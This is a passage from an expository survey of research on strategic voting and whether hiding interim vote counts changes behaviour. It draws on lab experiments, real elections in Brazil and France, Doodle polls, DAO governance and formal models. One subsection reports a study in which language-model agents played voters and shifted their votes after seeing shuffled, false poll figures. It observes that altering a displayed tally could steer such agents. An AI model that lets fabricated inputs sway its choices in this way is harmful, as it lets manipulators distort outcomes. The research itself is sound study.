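*Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues, 2019) reports a larger experiment with the same design, with more than 14,000 decisions from 520 people. Each person voted in up to 36 rounds and saw a poll of 1,000 voters each time. Most could earn 10, 5 or 0 cents a round, as before. The researchers wanted to find which theory best predicted a person's votes in some rounds from their votes in the others.

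Their own proposal combines how much a voter likes a candidate with how attainable that candidate looks. If $s(c)$ is candidate $c$'s share of the poll and $m$ is the number of candidates, attainability is

$$A(c) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\beta\left(s(c) - \frac{1}{m}\right)\right) + \frac{1}{2}$$

and the voter chooses the candidate with the highest value of

$$u(c)^{\alpha} \cdot A(c)^{2-\alpha}$$

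The full formula adds a small constant to $u(c)$ to avoid problems with zero values. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly the voter reacts to differences in the poll. When $\alpha$ is 2, she ignores the poll and votes truthfully, and when $\alpha$ is 0, she always votes for the leader.

Suppose a voter values C at 10, B at 5 and A at 0, and a poll puts A on 45 per cent, B on 40 and C on 15. With $\beta = 5$, attainability is about 0.26 for C and 0.60 for B. If $\alpha = 1$, B scores 3.0 and C scores 2.6, so she compromises and votes for B. If she gives her preferences slightly more weight, with $\alpha = 1.2$, C scores 5.5 and B scores 4.6, so she votes truthfully for C. Two people with identical preferences and information can therefore vote differently because they differ slightly in how much weight they give their preferences.

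This formula predicted individual votes better than any other theory Fairstein and colleagues tested. The next best was a version of local dominance to which they had added a tendency to vote for the leader when nobody else seemed able to win. Ordinary local dominance did much worse, as did the assumption that voters maximise their expected payoff. Both of those theories assume that a voter thinks about ties, because her vote counts only in a tie or near-tie. The participants seem to have judged each candidate's chances separately instead.

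The convergence theorems for best responses and local dominance therefore assume voters who are more calculating than the typical participant. This limits how much an organiser can infer from the theorems about real people.

No theory predicted votes well when people faced a dilemma. The new formula was wrong about 9 to 11 per cent of the time when the participant's favourite led the poll, but 36 to 40 per cent of the time when the poll ranked the candidates in exactly the reverse of her own order. In those reversed polls, all three candidates were common choices. Voters have the clearest motive to vote strategically in such polls, but it is hard to predict which of them will.

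If hiding the scores leads a voter to regard all candidates as equally popular, the formula predicts that she will vote for the one she likes best, because all of them have the same attainability. Fairstein and colleagues did not test this, because a poll preceded every vote.

### People who can change their votes

Tal and colleagues' other experiment is closer to a committee that votes repeatedly. Groups of three, five or seven people began with truthful votes, then took turns keeping or changing them. Each participant received 20, 10 or 0 cents, depending on where the final winner ranked in her assigned preferences. Voting stopped when everyone had kept the same vote for two rounds in a row, or at a limit of five to ten rounds that participants did not know in advance.

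People kept their vote in about 82 per cent of 940 moves, switched to a less preferred candidate in 12 per cent, and switched to a more preferred one in 6 per cent. They switched so rarely partly because one vote often could not improve the result.

Excluding participants who voted erratically or always truthfully, people made the best response in about 60 per cent of the cases where it required changing their vote. In about 35 per cent, they kept their vote and gave up the immediate gain. When the best response was to keep their vote, more than 90 per cent did so. The few who changed anyway accounted for almost a third of all changes to a less preferred candidate. Some may have been looking ahead to later rounds, which best-response theory leaves out.

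Voting settled in 84 per cent of the games with three people, 89 per cent with five and 75 per cent with seven, after three or four rounds on average. In almost all the games that settled, the group had reached a stable profile. Under plurality with these payoffs, voting always settles if people start with truthful ballots and then make only best responses, so the remaining games didn't settle because people made other moves or ran out of time.

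Participants in this experiment who always voted truthfully earned about as much on average as those who adapted their votes strategically. A voter who never adapts misses some chances to block her last choice, but she may also benefit when others compromise. However, the groups were small and the stakes were a few cents.

### Experiments that withhold information

Participants in all of these experiments saw a poll or the current votes. Estimating the effect of secrecy also requires people who vote without that information. Tyszler and Schram (2015) made this comparison in *Information and strategic voting*, a laboratory experiment in which groups of twelve people voted on three candidates under plurality. Each participant was randomly assigned the ranking A>B>C, B>C>A or C>A>B. In some sessions, participants knew only their own ranking and that all three rankings were equally likely. In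 others, they also learned how many people had each ranking.

A first choice was worth 10 points, a last choice 1, and a second choice either 3 or 8, depending on the treatment. Voters had less to lose by switching to their second choice when it was worth 8.

An uninformed voter does best by voting truthfully if everyone else does. The next table shows why for a voter who ranks A, B and C in that order. It lists the three most likely splits of the other eleven votes, which are equally probable, and the points she would gain or lose in each case by voting for B instead of A. A random draw breaks ties.

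| Other votes (A, B, C) | If she votes A | If she votes B | Change if B is worth 8 | Change if B is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 4 | Three-way tie | B wins | +1.7 | −1.7 |
| 4, 3, 4 | A wins | Three-way tie | −3.7 | −5.3 |
| 4, 4, 3 | A wins | B wins | −2.0 | −7.0 |

Across the three cases, the strategic vote yields an average of 1.3 fewer points than the truthful vote when B is worth 8, and 4.7 fewer when B is worth 3. Tyszler and Schram show that the truthful vote is still better when all other possible splits are included.

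Because people do not calculate this perfectly, Tyszler and Schram used quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people choose better options more often but still make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little. Using error rates estimated from earlier voting experiments, the model predicts that about 30 per cent of uninformed voters will vote for their second choice when it is worth 8 points, and less than a third as many when it is worth 3.

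Information changes the predicted share of strategic votes most among people who rarely miscalculate. As mistakes become rarer, that share falls to zero if people have no information, but stays at 22 to 24 per cent on average if they know how the rankings are distributed. Hiding this information should therefore prevent strategic votes that depend on calculation, but not those cast by people who switch because they hardly mind which of two candidates wins.

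The observed votes largely fitted the model. People voted strategically more often when their second choice was worth more, both with and without information. Informed voters also coordinated on the candidate with the most first-choice support.

Tyszler and Schram's follow-up, *Strategic Voting in Heterogeneous Electorates* (2013), mixed people with high and low values for their second choice in the same group. Five groups had no information about the others' preferences, six learned the distribution of rankings, and six learned both the distribution and how much the others valued their second choices. Tyszler and Schram again note that people voted truthfully more often when uninformed. Fairstein and colleagues (2018), summarising several laboratory studies, likewise report that strategic voting rises with what participants know about others' preferences and actions.

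This is the most direct evidence that withholding information reduces strategic voting but does not eliminate it. However, the informed participants learned other people's true preferences, while a tally shows only their votes, which may be strategic. They also voted only once in each election.

The uninformed participants knew less than most real voters. The experimenters had told them that every ranking was equally likely, so they had no reason to think that any candidate was ahead. Committee members who have talked to each other, or citizens who remember the last election, usually have some such reason. The experiment may therefore overstate what an organiser can achieve by hiding the scores.

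### Language models that receive altered polls

Researchers can now also run such comparisons with language models in place of people. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models play voters with different incomes, backgrounds and opinions. In each of ten runs per model, 100 simulated voters chose among seven candidates. They voted once without knowing how anyone else had voted, then voted again after seeing the totals and a reminder of their own choice.

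To measure how concentrated the votes were, Onami and colleagues used the effective number of candidates:

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j f_j^2}$$

where $f_j$ is candidate $j$'s share of the vote. Five candidates with equal support give a value of 5, and a split of 80 to 20 between two candidates gives about 1.5. The table compares an election for a single seat with one that shares out five seats in proportion to votes.

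| Model | One seat, before and after the poll | Five proportional seats, before and after the poll |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 2.89, then 2.45 | 2.99, then 2.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.61, then 1.48 | 4.84, then 2.44 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.22, then 2.27 | 4.40, then 2.20 |
| Gemma-4-12B-it | 2.59, then 1.80 | 2.95, then 2.15 |

With one seat, the fall looks like voters abandoning hopeless candidates. Nearly all the Qwen and Gemma agents that switched did so in a way that made strategic sense. But the instructions had pushed them towards this by warning that a vote for a hopeless candidate might be wasted, explicitly allowing strategic voting and pointing out the likely winner.

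Avoiding wasted votes is a much weaker explanation in the proportional election, where smaller parties can also win seats and the models were told in the instructions that few votes would be wasted. Votes still became more concentrated in all four models, so at least part of the change looks like a bandwagon effect. The effect was clearest in Llama, whose votes moved towards candidates who had been popular in the first vote, regardless of how many seats were available.

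Onami and colleagues then kept the first votes the same and varied the second set of instructions. Without a poll, Llama's effective number of candidates rose to about 4, so most of the earlier concentration of its votes depended on seeing the totals. Replacing the vote counts with ranks made little difference, and so did removing both the encouragement to vote strategically and the hint about likely winners.

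In another variation, Onami and colleagues shuffled the vote counts among the candidates, so that a candidate with little support might appear to lead. Gemma's votes became more widely spread under this treatment than under any other. Its agents were evidently responding to the published figures, even when they no longer matched the first votes. For the other models, the researchers do not single out a comparable effect from removing or shuffling the poll, so it is unclear how much of the change in those models' votes came from the scores and how much from being asked again.

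These results describe particular language models under particular instructions, so an organiser cannot use them to estimate how many people would switch. Ranks and full counts produced similar results, as they did with the human participants and the trained networks under plurality. The shuffled poll also points to a risk in votes that include software agents, since anyone who can alter the displayed tally may be able to shift votes without tampering with ballots.

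## What happened in real votes whose interim results were visible

When real voters see partial results, some seem to switch to the leader and others abstain. These responses need not be strategic. With three or more candidates, it is often impossible to tell from the totals whether voters acted strategically or followed a bandwagon. Supporters of a trailing candidate who switch to the leader may want to stop the runner-up or just to side with the winner.

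In a two-candidate race there is no compromise candidate, so a voter who cares only about who wins has no strategic reason to abandon her favorite. If she prefers B to A, voting for A instead of B either leaves the result unchanged or makes it worse for her, whatever the interim scores are. A shift toward the leader in a runoff must therefore have a cause other than strategic voting.

### Brazilians who voted after the count had begun

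Faulty fingerprint readers made such a comparison possible in Brazil's 2018 presidential election. Polling stations close at 5 p.m. local time, but people already in the queue may still vote. The authorities publish no results until 7 p.m. in Brasília, when voting ends in the westernmost time zone. In 2018 the readers often failed to recognise people, and some queues lasted beyond 7 p.m., so some people were still voting after the first results came out. Those results gave Jair Bolsonaro 48.8 per cent, Fernando Haddad 26.1 and Ciro Gomes 12.5. Bolsonaro was close to the 50 per cent he needed to avoid a runoff.

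Araújo and Gatto (2022), in *Casting ballots when knowing results*, compared voting machines that took their last vote after 7 p.m. with machines that had closed by then. The first group, which they treat as exposed to the results, contained 8,548 of about 454,000 machines in the first round. In the runoff it contained only 1,084, because the authorities had dealt with many of the faults. For each candidate they estimated

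$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta T_i + \gamma W_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where $Y_i$ is the candidate's share of the vote at machine $i$, and $T_i$ is 1 if the machine was exposed and 0 if not. $W_i$ stands for other things that might matter, including how late the machine closed, how often its fingerprint reader failed, the time zone, turnout, and voters' age, sex and schooling. The estimated effect of exposure is $\beta$. The argument is that technical faults, which have nothing to do with politics, decided which queues lasted past 7 p.m.

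| Share of the vote | First round, change in points | Runoff, change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Bolsonaro, in the lead | +5.69 | +11.76 |
| Haddad, second | −7.41 | −12.14 |
| Gomes, third | −1.97 | not a candidate |
| Blank ballots | +0.31 | +0.62 |
| Null ballots | −0.73 | −0.44 |

Strategic voting could explain part of the first-round shift. A Gomes supporter who preferred Bolsonaro to Haddad could help Bolsonaro win outright by switching to him. But Haddad lost far more than Gomes did, and Haddad's supporters had good reason to stay with him, since every vote for him helped keep Bolsonaro below 50 per cent. In the runoff, voters could not gain by deserting their preferred candidate, yet the estimated shift was twice as large.

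Bolsonaro's share could also have risen because Haddad's supporters gave up and left the queue. Araújo and Gatto think this unlikely, because they hold turnout constant and the numbers of blank and null ballots hardly changed. They also considered whether long waits might have helped Bolsonaro, who ran as an outsider, by turning people against established parties. However, at machines that closed late but before 7 p.m., he did 2.8 points worse than expected in the first round and 1.1 points worse in the runoff.

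### Doubts about the Brazilian estimates

The runoff estimate looks too large. The average machine recorded 255 votes, so a gain of 11.76 points is about 30 votes. At a typical exposed machine, at least 30 people would have had to vote after 7 p.m. and switch sides. Araújo and Gatto could not tell how many people voted that late, because ballots are secret and they had only each machine's totals for the whole day. But even if a quarter of all voters did, nearly half of them would have had to switch, in a bitterly polarised election.

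Much of the problem probably comes from Acre, a state in the far west where voting ends at exactly 7 p.m. Brasília time. A machine there counts as exposed if it closed one minute late, even if only one or two people voted in that minute. When Araújo and Gatto leave Acre out, the runoff estimate jumps from 11.76 to 49.89 points and its standard error grows tenfold, which suggests that very few exposed machines remain. In the same calculation, null ballots fall by 17.8 points, which is hardly possible because they averaged only 7.3 per cent of the vote. Araújo and Gatto call these results consistent with their main findings, but the original estimate may partly reflect differences between Acre and the rest of Brazil.

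The first-round estimate rests on many more machines and barely changes without Acre, but it depends on the assumption that each extra minute of delay goes with the same fall in Bolsonaro's share, about 0.065 points. In the Brasília time zone, a machine had to close two hours late to count as exposed. The model predicts that this delay would lower his share by 7.8 points, and the estimated effect of exposure offsets 5.7 points of that fall. An exposed machine would still have given Bolsonaro about two points less than one with similar voters that closed on time. If the effect of delay levels off after the first hour, the model would show a gain for Bolsonaro from exposure even if nobody in the queue had seen a result.

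In the first round of the 2014 election, the exposed places had given Haddad's party 4.8 points more than other places with similar voters, and its main rival 8 points less. Araújo and Gatto find this reassuring because it suggests that these places did not already lean to the right. But it shows that differences as large as the estimated effect can exist without exposure to results.

The first round therefore provides some evidence that votes shifted to the leader. The runoff was supposed to rule out strategic voting as the cause, but it provides much less evidence than its small standard error implies.

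### French territories that used to vote after the announcement

A reform in France allows a comparison of voting in the same places before and after the result was hidden from them. French television announces the presidential result at 8 p.m. Paris time on Sunday, using exit polls and early counts that are usually within 0.3 points of each candidate's final share. Until 2005, territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, cast some or all of their votes after this announcement. They now vote on Saturday. They have only about 1.5 per cent of the electorate, so they could hardly ever have changed the result once the mainland had voted.

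Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared these territories with those east of the mainland, which had always voted before the announcement. Between 2002 and 2007, turnout rose from 46 to 65 per cent in the west and from 55 to 64 per cent in the east, so the rise was about 10 points larger in the west. From their regression, they conclude that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 points.

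The estimates range from 6 to 18 points when six elections and the mainland are included, depending mainly on how they account for trends in turnout. The reform had no statistically significant effect in parliamentary elections, where the local seat was still undecided when the western territories voted, but that comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* finds a smaller fall in turnout, of 3 to 4 points, after Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls before voting in the runoff had ended.

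A fall in turnout makes sense among people who vote to influence the result, because going to the polling station takes time and can't change a result that others have already settled.

Evidence that the announcement also helped the leader is weaker. Morton and colleagues compared the leader's margin over the runner-up in the western territories with the margin in the rest of France. Before the reform, each extra point of lead elsewhere was associated with a lead 1.18 points larger in the west. After the reform, it was associated with a lead 4.04 points smaller. These slopes do not measure how many points the leader gained from the announcement.

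The second slope rests on four rounds of voting. Nicolas Sarkozy led by 5.3 and 6.1 points in the two rounds of 2007, and François Hollande led by about 1.5 and 3.3 in 2012. A territory that preferred Hollande would show a poor margin for the leader in 2007, when the national lead was large, and a good one in 2012, when it was small. That preference alone would produce a steep negative slope, even without a bandwagon effect. Morton and colleagues also say they cannot tell whether people switched to the leader or the loser's supporters stayed at home.

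Late voters may learn useful things besides the interim score, such as which candidates have withdrawn. Morton and colleagues describe a study by Meredith and Malhotra of California's 2008 presidential primary, in which some small precincts had to vote entirely by post. Candidates who had withdrawn by election day did better in those precincts than in precincts where people could choose when to vote. Barack Obama, then the front-runner, did worse in them, which may be a sign of bandwagon voting in the other precincts.

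### Doodle polls with open and hidden answers

Doodle lets a poll's creator decide whether people can see earlier answers. *Strategic Voting Behavior in Doodle Polls* (Zou, Meir and Parkes, 2015) compared 345,297 open polls with 7,390 hidden ones, all created in the United States between July and September 2011. People approved 53 per cent of the time slots in open polls and 39 per cent in hidden ones. Their answers also agreed more closely with earlier answers in open polls.

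The extra approvals went to very popular and very unpopular slots. The next table covers people who answered eleventh and approved a slot that all ten people before them had approved. It shows how often they also approved other slots.

| Earlier approvals, out of ten | Open polls | Hidden polls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 5% |
| 1 | 20% | 9% |
| 4 | 44% | 55% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 70% | 69% |
| 9 | 76% | 76% |

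In open polls, these respondents approved slots with little chance of winning more often and moderately popular slots less often. Zou and colleagues suggest that people want to look flexible without risking an inconvenient meeting. Suppose a woman could attend on Tuesday or Friday but would rather avoid both. If Tuesday has five approvals out of ten, hers might help it win, so she leaves it blank. If Friday has none, she can safely approve it to appear cooperative. When a slot is already very popular, she may approve it to go along with the group or because more people could attend.

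Standard theories of approval voting do not predict this pattern. Zou and colleagues simulated voters who followed the Leader Rule, approving every slot they preferred to the current leader, but these voters added approvals to middling slots as well. If people didn't bother to check their diaries for hopeless slots, they would approve fewer of them, but real voters approved more. A rule in which voters try to look cooperative reproduced the pattern, but Zou and colleagues designed it after seeing the data and adjusted it to match the average number of approvals.

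The comparison has two weaknesses as a guide to whether to hide a tally. People choose whether to hide answers, and they may hide them for different kinds of event, which could explain part of the gap between 53 and 39 per cent. Open polls also show names, both during the poll and afterwards. If people approve hopeless slots to impress colleagues, hiding the names could stop them even if the totals stayed visible. Zou and colleagues recommend studying the effects of visible names and visible totals separately.

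*Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* reports that Romero, Reinecke and Robert (2017), in *The Influence of Early Respondents*, examined more than 1.3 million Doodle polls and found that early voters influence the result more than late ones. *Togedule* (2025), which presents a scheduling tool, explains that the first answers start an information cascade, in which people follow earlier respondents, leaving later ones with fewer options. Groups were more likely to find a common time when the poll hid the few people with the least availability. Partial hiding may therefore help a group coordinate, although it also hides those people's constraints.

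People differ widely in how they respond to earlier votes. Wikipedia's editors vote publicly, one after another, on whether to promote a colleague. *Governance in Social Media* (2010) examined editors who had each voted in several hundred of these elections. At the same level of earlier support, some were much less likely than others to vote in favor, so an average bandwagon effect may describe very few individual voters.

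### Token holders who watch the count

Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, manage shared funds and software through online votes. People usually get votes in proportion to the tokens they hold, which anyone can buy. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 48 DAOs. In all but one, everyone can see each vote immediately, along with a running total.

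A large holder can wait until the last moment and then cast enough votes to decide the result before anyone can respond, a tactic known as vote sniping. Three of the organisations, Angle, Origin and Frax, extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum (the minimum number of votes it needs) late in the voting period. On the last day, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal. Extensions give opponents time to react, but they delay the decision, which can be harmful when the proposal is an urgent security fix.

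The running total can also discourage people from voting. Pahari and colleagues note that token holders who see their side winning may not bother to vote, especially where recording a vote on the blockchain costs a fee. Fees also deter voters when there is no visible lead. Uniswap, for instance, attracts more voters to its free preliminary polls than to its binding votes, so low turnout in a binding vote does not by itself show that people thought the result was settled.

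Holders may also copy influential members, which researchers call herding. Pahari and colleagues cite work by Austgen and colleagues showing that private voting reduces the concentration of power that herding causes. Illuvium, the only organisation in their survey that hides its count, encrypts votes until the deadline and then reveals how everyone voted. Members may therefore still follow a powerful holder whose vote they can guess if they expect others to check their own votes afterwards.

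Comparing Illuvium with the other organisations cannot show how much difference encryption makes, because they also differ in their members, rules and proposals. A convincing test would compare one organisation's votes before and after it began to encrypt them, or compare similar proposals with and without encryption. Pahari and colleagues' survey of rules makes neither comparison, so it does not establish how much secrecy would reduce sniping, herding or abstention.

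### When it pays to vote early or late

*Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* models these choices with three voters, each representing a bloc of equal size. One always supports a proposal, one always opposes it, and the third, a swing voter, follows the count. Voting lasts two periods, with the tally published in between, and nobody can take back a vote.

A committed voter gets a payoff of 1 if her side wins and −1 if it loses, and voting reduces her payoff by $c$, which is less than 1. The swing voter arrives in the first period with probability $q_1$, in the second with $q_2$, and otherwise does not vote. She backs whichever side led at the start of that period and tosses a coin if the sides were tied. A coin toss also decides a tied result.

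If the swing voter never arrives in the first period but may arrive in the second, committed voters do best to vote early. Suppose voting reduces a voter's utility by 0.2 and the swing voter arrives in the second period half the time. The table shows what a committed voter can expect.

| Her choice | Opponent votes early | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Vote early | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Wait, then vote | −0.7 | −0.2 |

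If a committed voter waits while her opponent votes early, the swing voter will follow the opponent, so her late vote can force a tie only if the swing voter doesn't vote. Voting early is better for her whether her opponent votes early or waits. Both committed voters therefore vote early, and their votes cancel out.

If the swing voter always arrives in the first period, the committed voters do better to wait. Votes within a period are simultaneous, so voting early cannot influence her, while waiting reveals which side she chose. In equilibrium, the committed voter whose side is behind then votes with probability $c$, and the one whose side is ahead votes with probability $1-c$. The voter who is ahead sometimes abstains and relies on the swing voter's ballot, which saves her the cost of voting. Each committed voter's expected payoff is $-c/2$, compared with $-c$ from voting early.

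In other cases, whether waiting is an equilibrium depends on the cost of voting. If the swing voter arrives early with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays away, waiting is an equilibrium only when the cost is above a third. At lower costs, a committed voter gains by voting early, because her opponent may mistake her ballot for the swing voter's and decide not to respond. The lowest cost at which waiting is an equilibrium averages 0.57 in simulations where committed voters would still vote if nobody voted in the first period, and 0.76 where they would not. For some other values, committed voters choose at random between voting early and late.

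The model explains why the same public tally can produce either an early rush or a last-minute one, depending on when undecided people vote. But it has only three voters and assumes the bandwagon effect rather than explaining it. Committed voters always support their own side, so they can choose strategically when to vote but not whom to vote for.

### What changes if the count is hidden

The paper does not solve the case of a hidden count, but its payoffs give the answer if the swing voter then tosses a coin. Let $q$ be the probability that she votes at all. A committed voter's ballot then improves her expected result by $1 - q/2$, whether or not her opponent votes, so she votes if

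$$c < 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

and gains nothing by choosing one period over the other.

| Reason to time a vote or abstain | If the count is hidden |
|---|---|
| Vote early to create a lead that others will follow | Disappears |
| Wait to see whether another vote is needed | Disappears |
| Vote at the last moment, once the required number of votes is clear | Disappears |
| Copy whoever is ahead | Remains only if people learn or guess who that is |
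| Abstain because the result seems settled | Remains if polls or earlier votes make it seem so |
| Abstain because voting costs too much | Remains |
| Wait for news about the candidates or proposal | Remains |

Hiding the count can raise or lower turnout in this model. If the swing voter always arrives early and the cost of voting is 0.2, on average one of the two committed voters votes when the count is visible, and both vote when it is hidden. If half the time she arrives only in the second period and the cost is 0.9, both committed voters vote early when the count is visible. Neither votes when it is hidden, and each side still has an even chance of winning.

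## Whether strategic revision makes the result better or worse

In the seventeen-voter plurality election, A wins when scores are hidden and everyone votes truthfully. When scores are visible, B wins. Ten of the seventeen voters prefer B to A, so revision seems to have produced the better winner of the two. But C, who would beat either of them in a two-way contest, loses in both cases. The harm an organiser does by preventing voters from adapting therefore depends on what counts as a good winner.

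### Measuring the quality of a winner

One measure of the result's quality is the winner's truthful score, meaning the points the candidate would get if everyone voted truthfully. Another is total utility, the sum of what all voters receive when each gets $u_1$ if her first choice wins, $u_2$ if her second choice wins, and so on. A third is Condorcet efficiency, which is how often a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one.

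| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful plurality score | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Total utility, if first, second and last choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Two-way contests won | 0 | 1 | 2 |

By plurality score, B is as good a winner as A, and C would be a poor one. By total utility, B is better than A, and C is better than B if people value their second choice enough. If a first choice is worth 1, a second choice $x$ and a last choice 0, B's total is $7+3x$ and C's is $3+14x$, so C is ahead only if $x$ is greater than 4/11, or about 0.36.

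### The worst that best responses can do

Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013), in *How Bad Is Selfish Voting?*, used the truthful score. They adapted the price of anarchy, a ratio from game theory that compares the best possible outcome with the worst stable one. Since any candidate can win in some stable profile under plurality, they counted only the stable profiles that voters can reach by starting truthfully and making best responses one at a time. If $w_0$ is the truthful winner, $w^*$ the final winner and $s$ the truthful score, their dynamic price of anarchy is

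$$\max \frac{s(w_0)}{s(w^*)}$$

over all possible preferences and all orders of moves.

Under plurality, the final winner has at most one fewer first-choice supporter than the truthful winner. This holds for the same reason as convergence does. The winning score never falls, and only contenders (candidates within one vote of winning) gain votes, so a candidate who starts two votes behind can never win. With 1,000 voters and five candidates, the truthful winner has at least 200 first choices, so the final winner has at least 199.

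Veto has the same one-point limit with three candidates, but with four or more, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of candidates. The smallest case in Brânzei and colleagues' construction has four candidates and 53 voters. Two voters rank the truthful winner last, giving that candidate a truthful score of 51, and 37 rank the eventual winner last, giving that candidate 16. The eventual winner seems to have little chance at first, so many of these 37 voters veto stronger rivals instead. After 40 moves, 26 of the 37 vetoes have shifted to other candidates, and no single voter can undo the result.

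Borda is worse, because with at least four candidates the ratio of the truthful winner's score to the final winner's truthful score can grow in proportion to the number of voters. A candidate can get at most $m-1$ points per voter, so the truthful winner's score can't grow any faster than that. In these cases, the final winner's truthful score therefore stays below a fixed limit however large the electorate becomes, which means that all but a fixed number of voters rank that winner last.

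These worst cases rely on carefully chosen preferences and a carefully chosen order of moves, so they do not show how often revision does such damage. Brânzei and colleagues also accept that score is a debatable measure of quality. The reassuring result for plurality covers only voters who move when their one ballot decides the winner. It does not cover, for example, an election where A, B and C start with 45, 40 and 15 votes and every C supporter moves to B. B then wins, although it was the first choice of five fewer voters than A.

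In *How Bad is Selfish Doodle Voting?*, Anthony and Chung (2018) assumed that participants in Doodle polls vote sincerely, yet found no limit on how much the group can lose, even at the best stable outcome. They also give conditions under which stable outcomes are good.

### Why a close race goes to the majority's choice

*Strategic Behavior is Bliss* keeps plurality and best responses but evaluates the winner by total utility. Its main lemma is that in elections with exactly two contenders, best responses always elect the one more voters prefer, or the tie-break winner if the numbers are equal. Supporters of the other candidates take turns moving to the contender they prefer, until one side has nobody left to move.

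A majority's choice can lower total utility if the minority cares more about the outcome. In an election with twenty voters, A and B have 7 truthful votes each, C has 6, and A wins ties.

| Voters | Ranking | Utility if A wins | Utility if B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A, C, B | 14 | 0 |
| 7 | B, A, C | 7 | 14 |
| 4 | C, B, A | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | C, A, B | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 23 | 18 |

Eleven voters prefer B to A, so B wins after C's supporters change their votes. Total utility falls by 5 because A's supporters rank B last, while B's supporters rank A second. With 200 voters, the same construction lowers total utility by 65. The paper proves that the largest possible loss grows in proportion to the number of voters whenever a second choice is worth more than a last choice.

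On average, however, revision raises total utility if all rankings are equally likely and voters' preferences are independent. The proof sorts elections by their number of contenders. With one contender nobody can change the result. With two, the probability of such a close race among $n$ voters is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The contenders' own supporters balance out on average, so the outcome depends on everyone else, who split almost evenly but typically leave one side ahead by about $\sqrt{n}$ people. Giving that side its preferred winner adds utility of the same order, and the average gain is roughly

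$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \times \sqrt{n} = 1$$

up to a constant factor. Races with three or more contenders are too rare to cancel it in a large electorate.

This gain holds whatever order voters revise their votes in. However, it is a total for the whole electorate and does not grow with the number of voters, so each person's share shrinks towards zero as more people vote.

### Preferences for which revision does harm on average

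*Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* drops the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. It considers elections with three candidates in which only four of the six possible rankings occur.

| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | p |
| B, C, A | p |
| C, B, A | 1/2 − p |
| C, A, B | 1/2 − p |

The probability $p$ lies between 1/3 and 1/2, so A and B are the likely leaders. B's supporters rank A last, while A's supporters rank B second, so in a close race B usually gives higher total utility than A. Revision sometimes switches the winner from A to B and sometimes from B to A, and the resulting large gains and losses in utility nearly cancel.

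Two smaller effects determine whether revision makes the result better or worse on average. The first is that revision gives the majority of C's supporters the contender they prefer, which adds more utility when C has more supporters. The second is that the tie-break favours A. If the number of voters is even, C's supporters can split evenly only when A and B are tied, and A then still wins although B would be better. If the number is odd, they can split evenly only when A or B leads by one vote, and the leader then still wins.

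In a large enough electorate with an even number of voters, average total utility therefore falls if fewer than a fifth of voters put C first ($p$ above 0.4) and rises if more do. With an odd number of voters, it always rises. One extra voter may reverse the effect, so an organiser can hardly plan around it. If one candidate can expect more first choices than any other, close races become so rare that the average effect almost disappears. According to the paper, earlier simulations and experiments with people were inconclusive about whether revision improves welfare.

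Revision matters far more if people change their votes without expecting to decide the result alone. When two candidates are well ahead of the rest, the voters in Weigel and colleagues' model produce the same result as a sincere runoff between those two. The runner-up can win even from far behind if a majority prefers that candidate to the leader. Such a runoff cannot elect someone who loses every two-way contest, as A does in the seventeen-voter example, but it also rules out C, who starts in third place.

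### How often voters find the Condorcet winner

Reijngoud and Endriss measured this in 10,000 simulated elections like those described earlier, each with 50 voters, five candidates and a Condorcet winner. In one experiment the voters were "pragmatists", who look at the published order of the candidates and move their favourite among the top two, or the top three, to the top of their ballots.

These polls made the Condorcet winner win significantly more often under plurality, the single transferable vote and Bucklin, which counts first choices, then adds second choices and so on until a candidate has support from a majority of voters. Borda showed no significant change. Copeland, which is Condorcet-consistent, still elected the Condorcet winner every time.

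Under plurality and Bucklin, a Condorcet winner who reaches the top two wins once everyone backs their favourite of the two. Votes can still split when voters choose among the top three, so choosing between the top two usually gave better results. But with more than twelve candidates, the Condorcet winner often missed the top two, and choosing among the top three gave better results under plurality.

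In the other experiment, plurality voters made only safe changes. As before, publishing the scores helped the Condorcet winner. Publishing only the order of the candidates made no significant difference overall, as it helped when there were many candidates relative to voters and did harm when there were few.

A pragmatist needs only the order. A cautious strategist wants to know whether one ballot could change the winner, which she can't determine from the order alone, so she may change her ballot too often or too rarely. The results therefore differ because voters use the same published order differently. Participants in Tal and colleagues' poll experiment seem closer to pragmatists, since they mostly followed the order and often compromised when their vote could not matter.

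*Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting* (Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues, 2013) reports similar simulations with the "second chance" and "best upgrade" changes described earlier. "Second chance" requires a voter to know only the current winner, whereas "best upgrade" requires the scores under scoring rules. With these changes, the Condorcet winner won more often under most rules, but not under Borda or veto. "Best upgrade" helped considerably more, because it can promote a candidate whom a voter ranks below second place. Under the single transferable vote, it raised Condorcet efficiency above 95 per cent.

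Neither change can unseat a Condorcet winner under Copeland or maximin, because voters rearrange only candidates they rank above the current winner. There is no such guarantee when voters can revise their ballots without restriction. Reijngoud and Endriss give an example in which two voters elect A although both prefer C. The rule removes any candidate whom everyone ranks below some other candidate, then elects the alphabetically first of those who remain. One voter ranks B, C, A and the other C, A, B, so A is removed and B wins the truthful vote. The second voter cannot elect C, but she prefers A to B, so she moves A to the top of her ballot. A then stays in the contest and wins.

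### Voters who know different things

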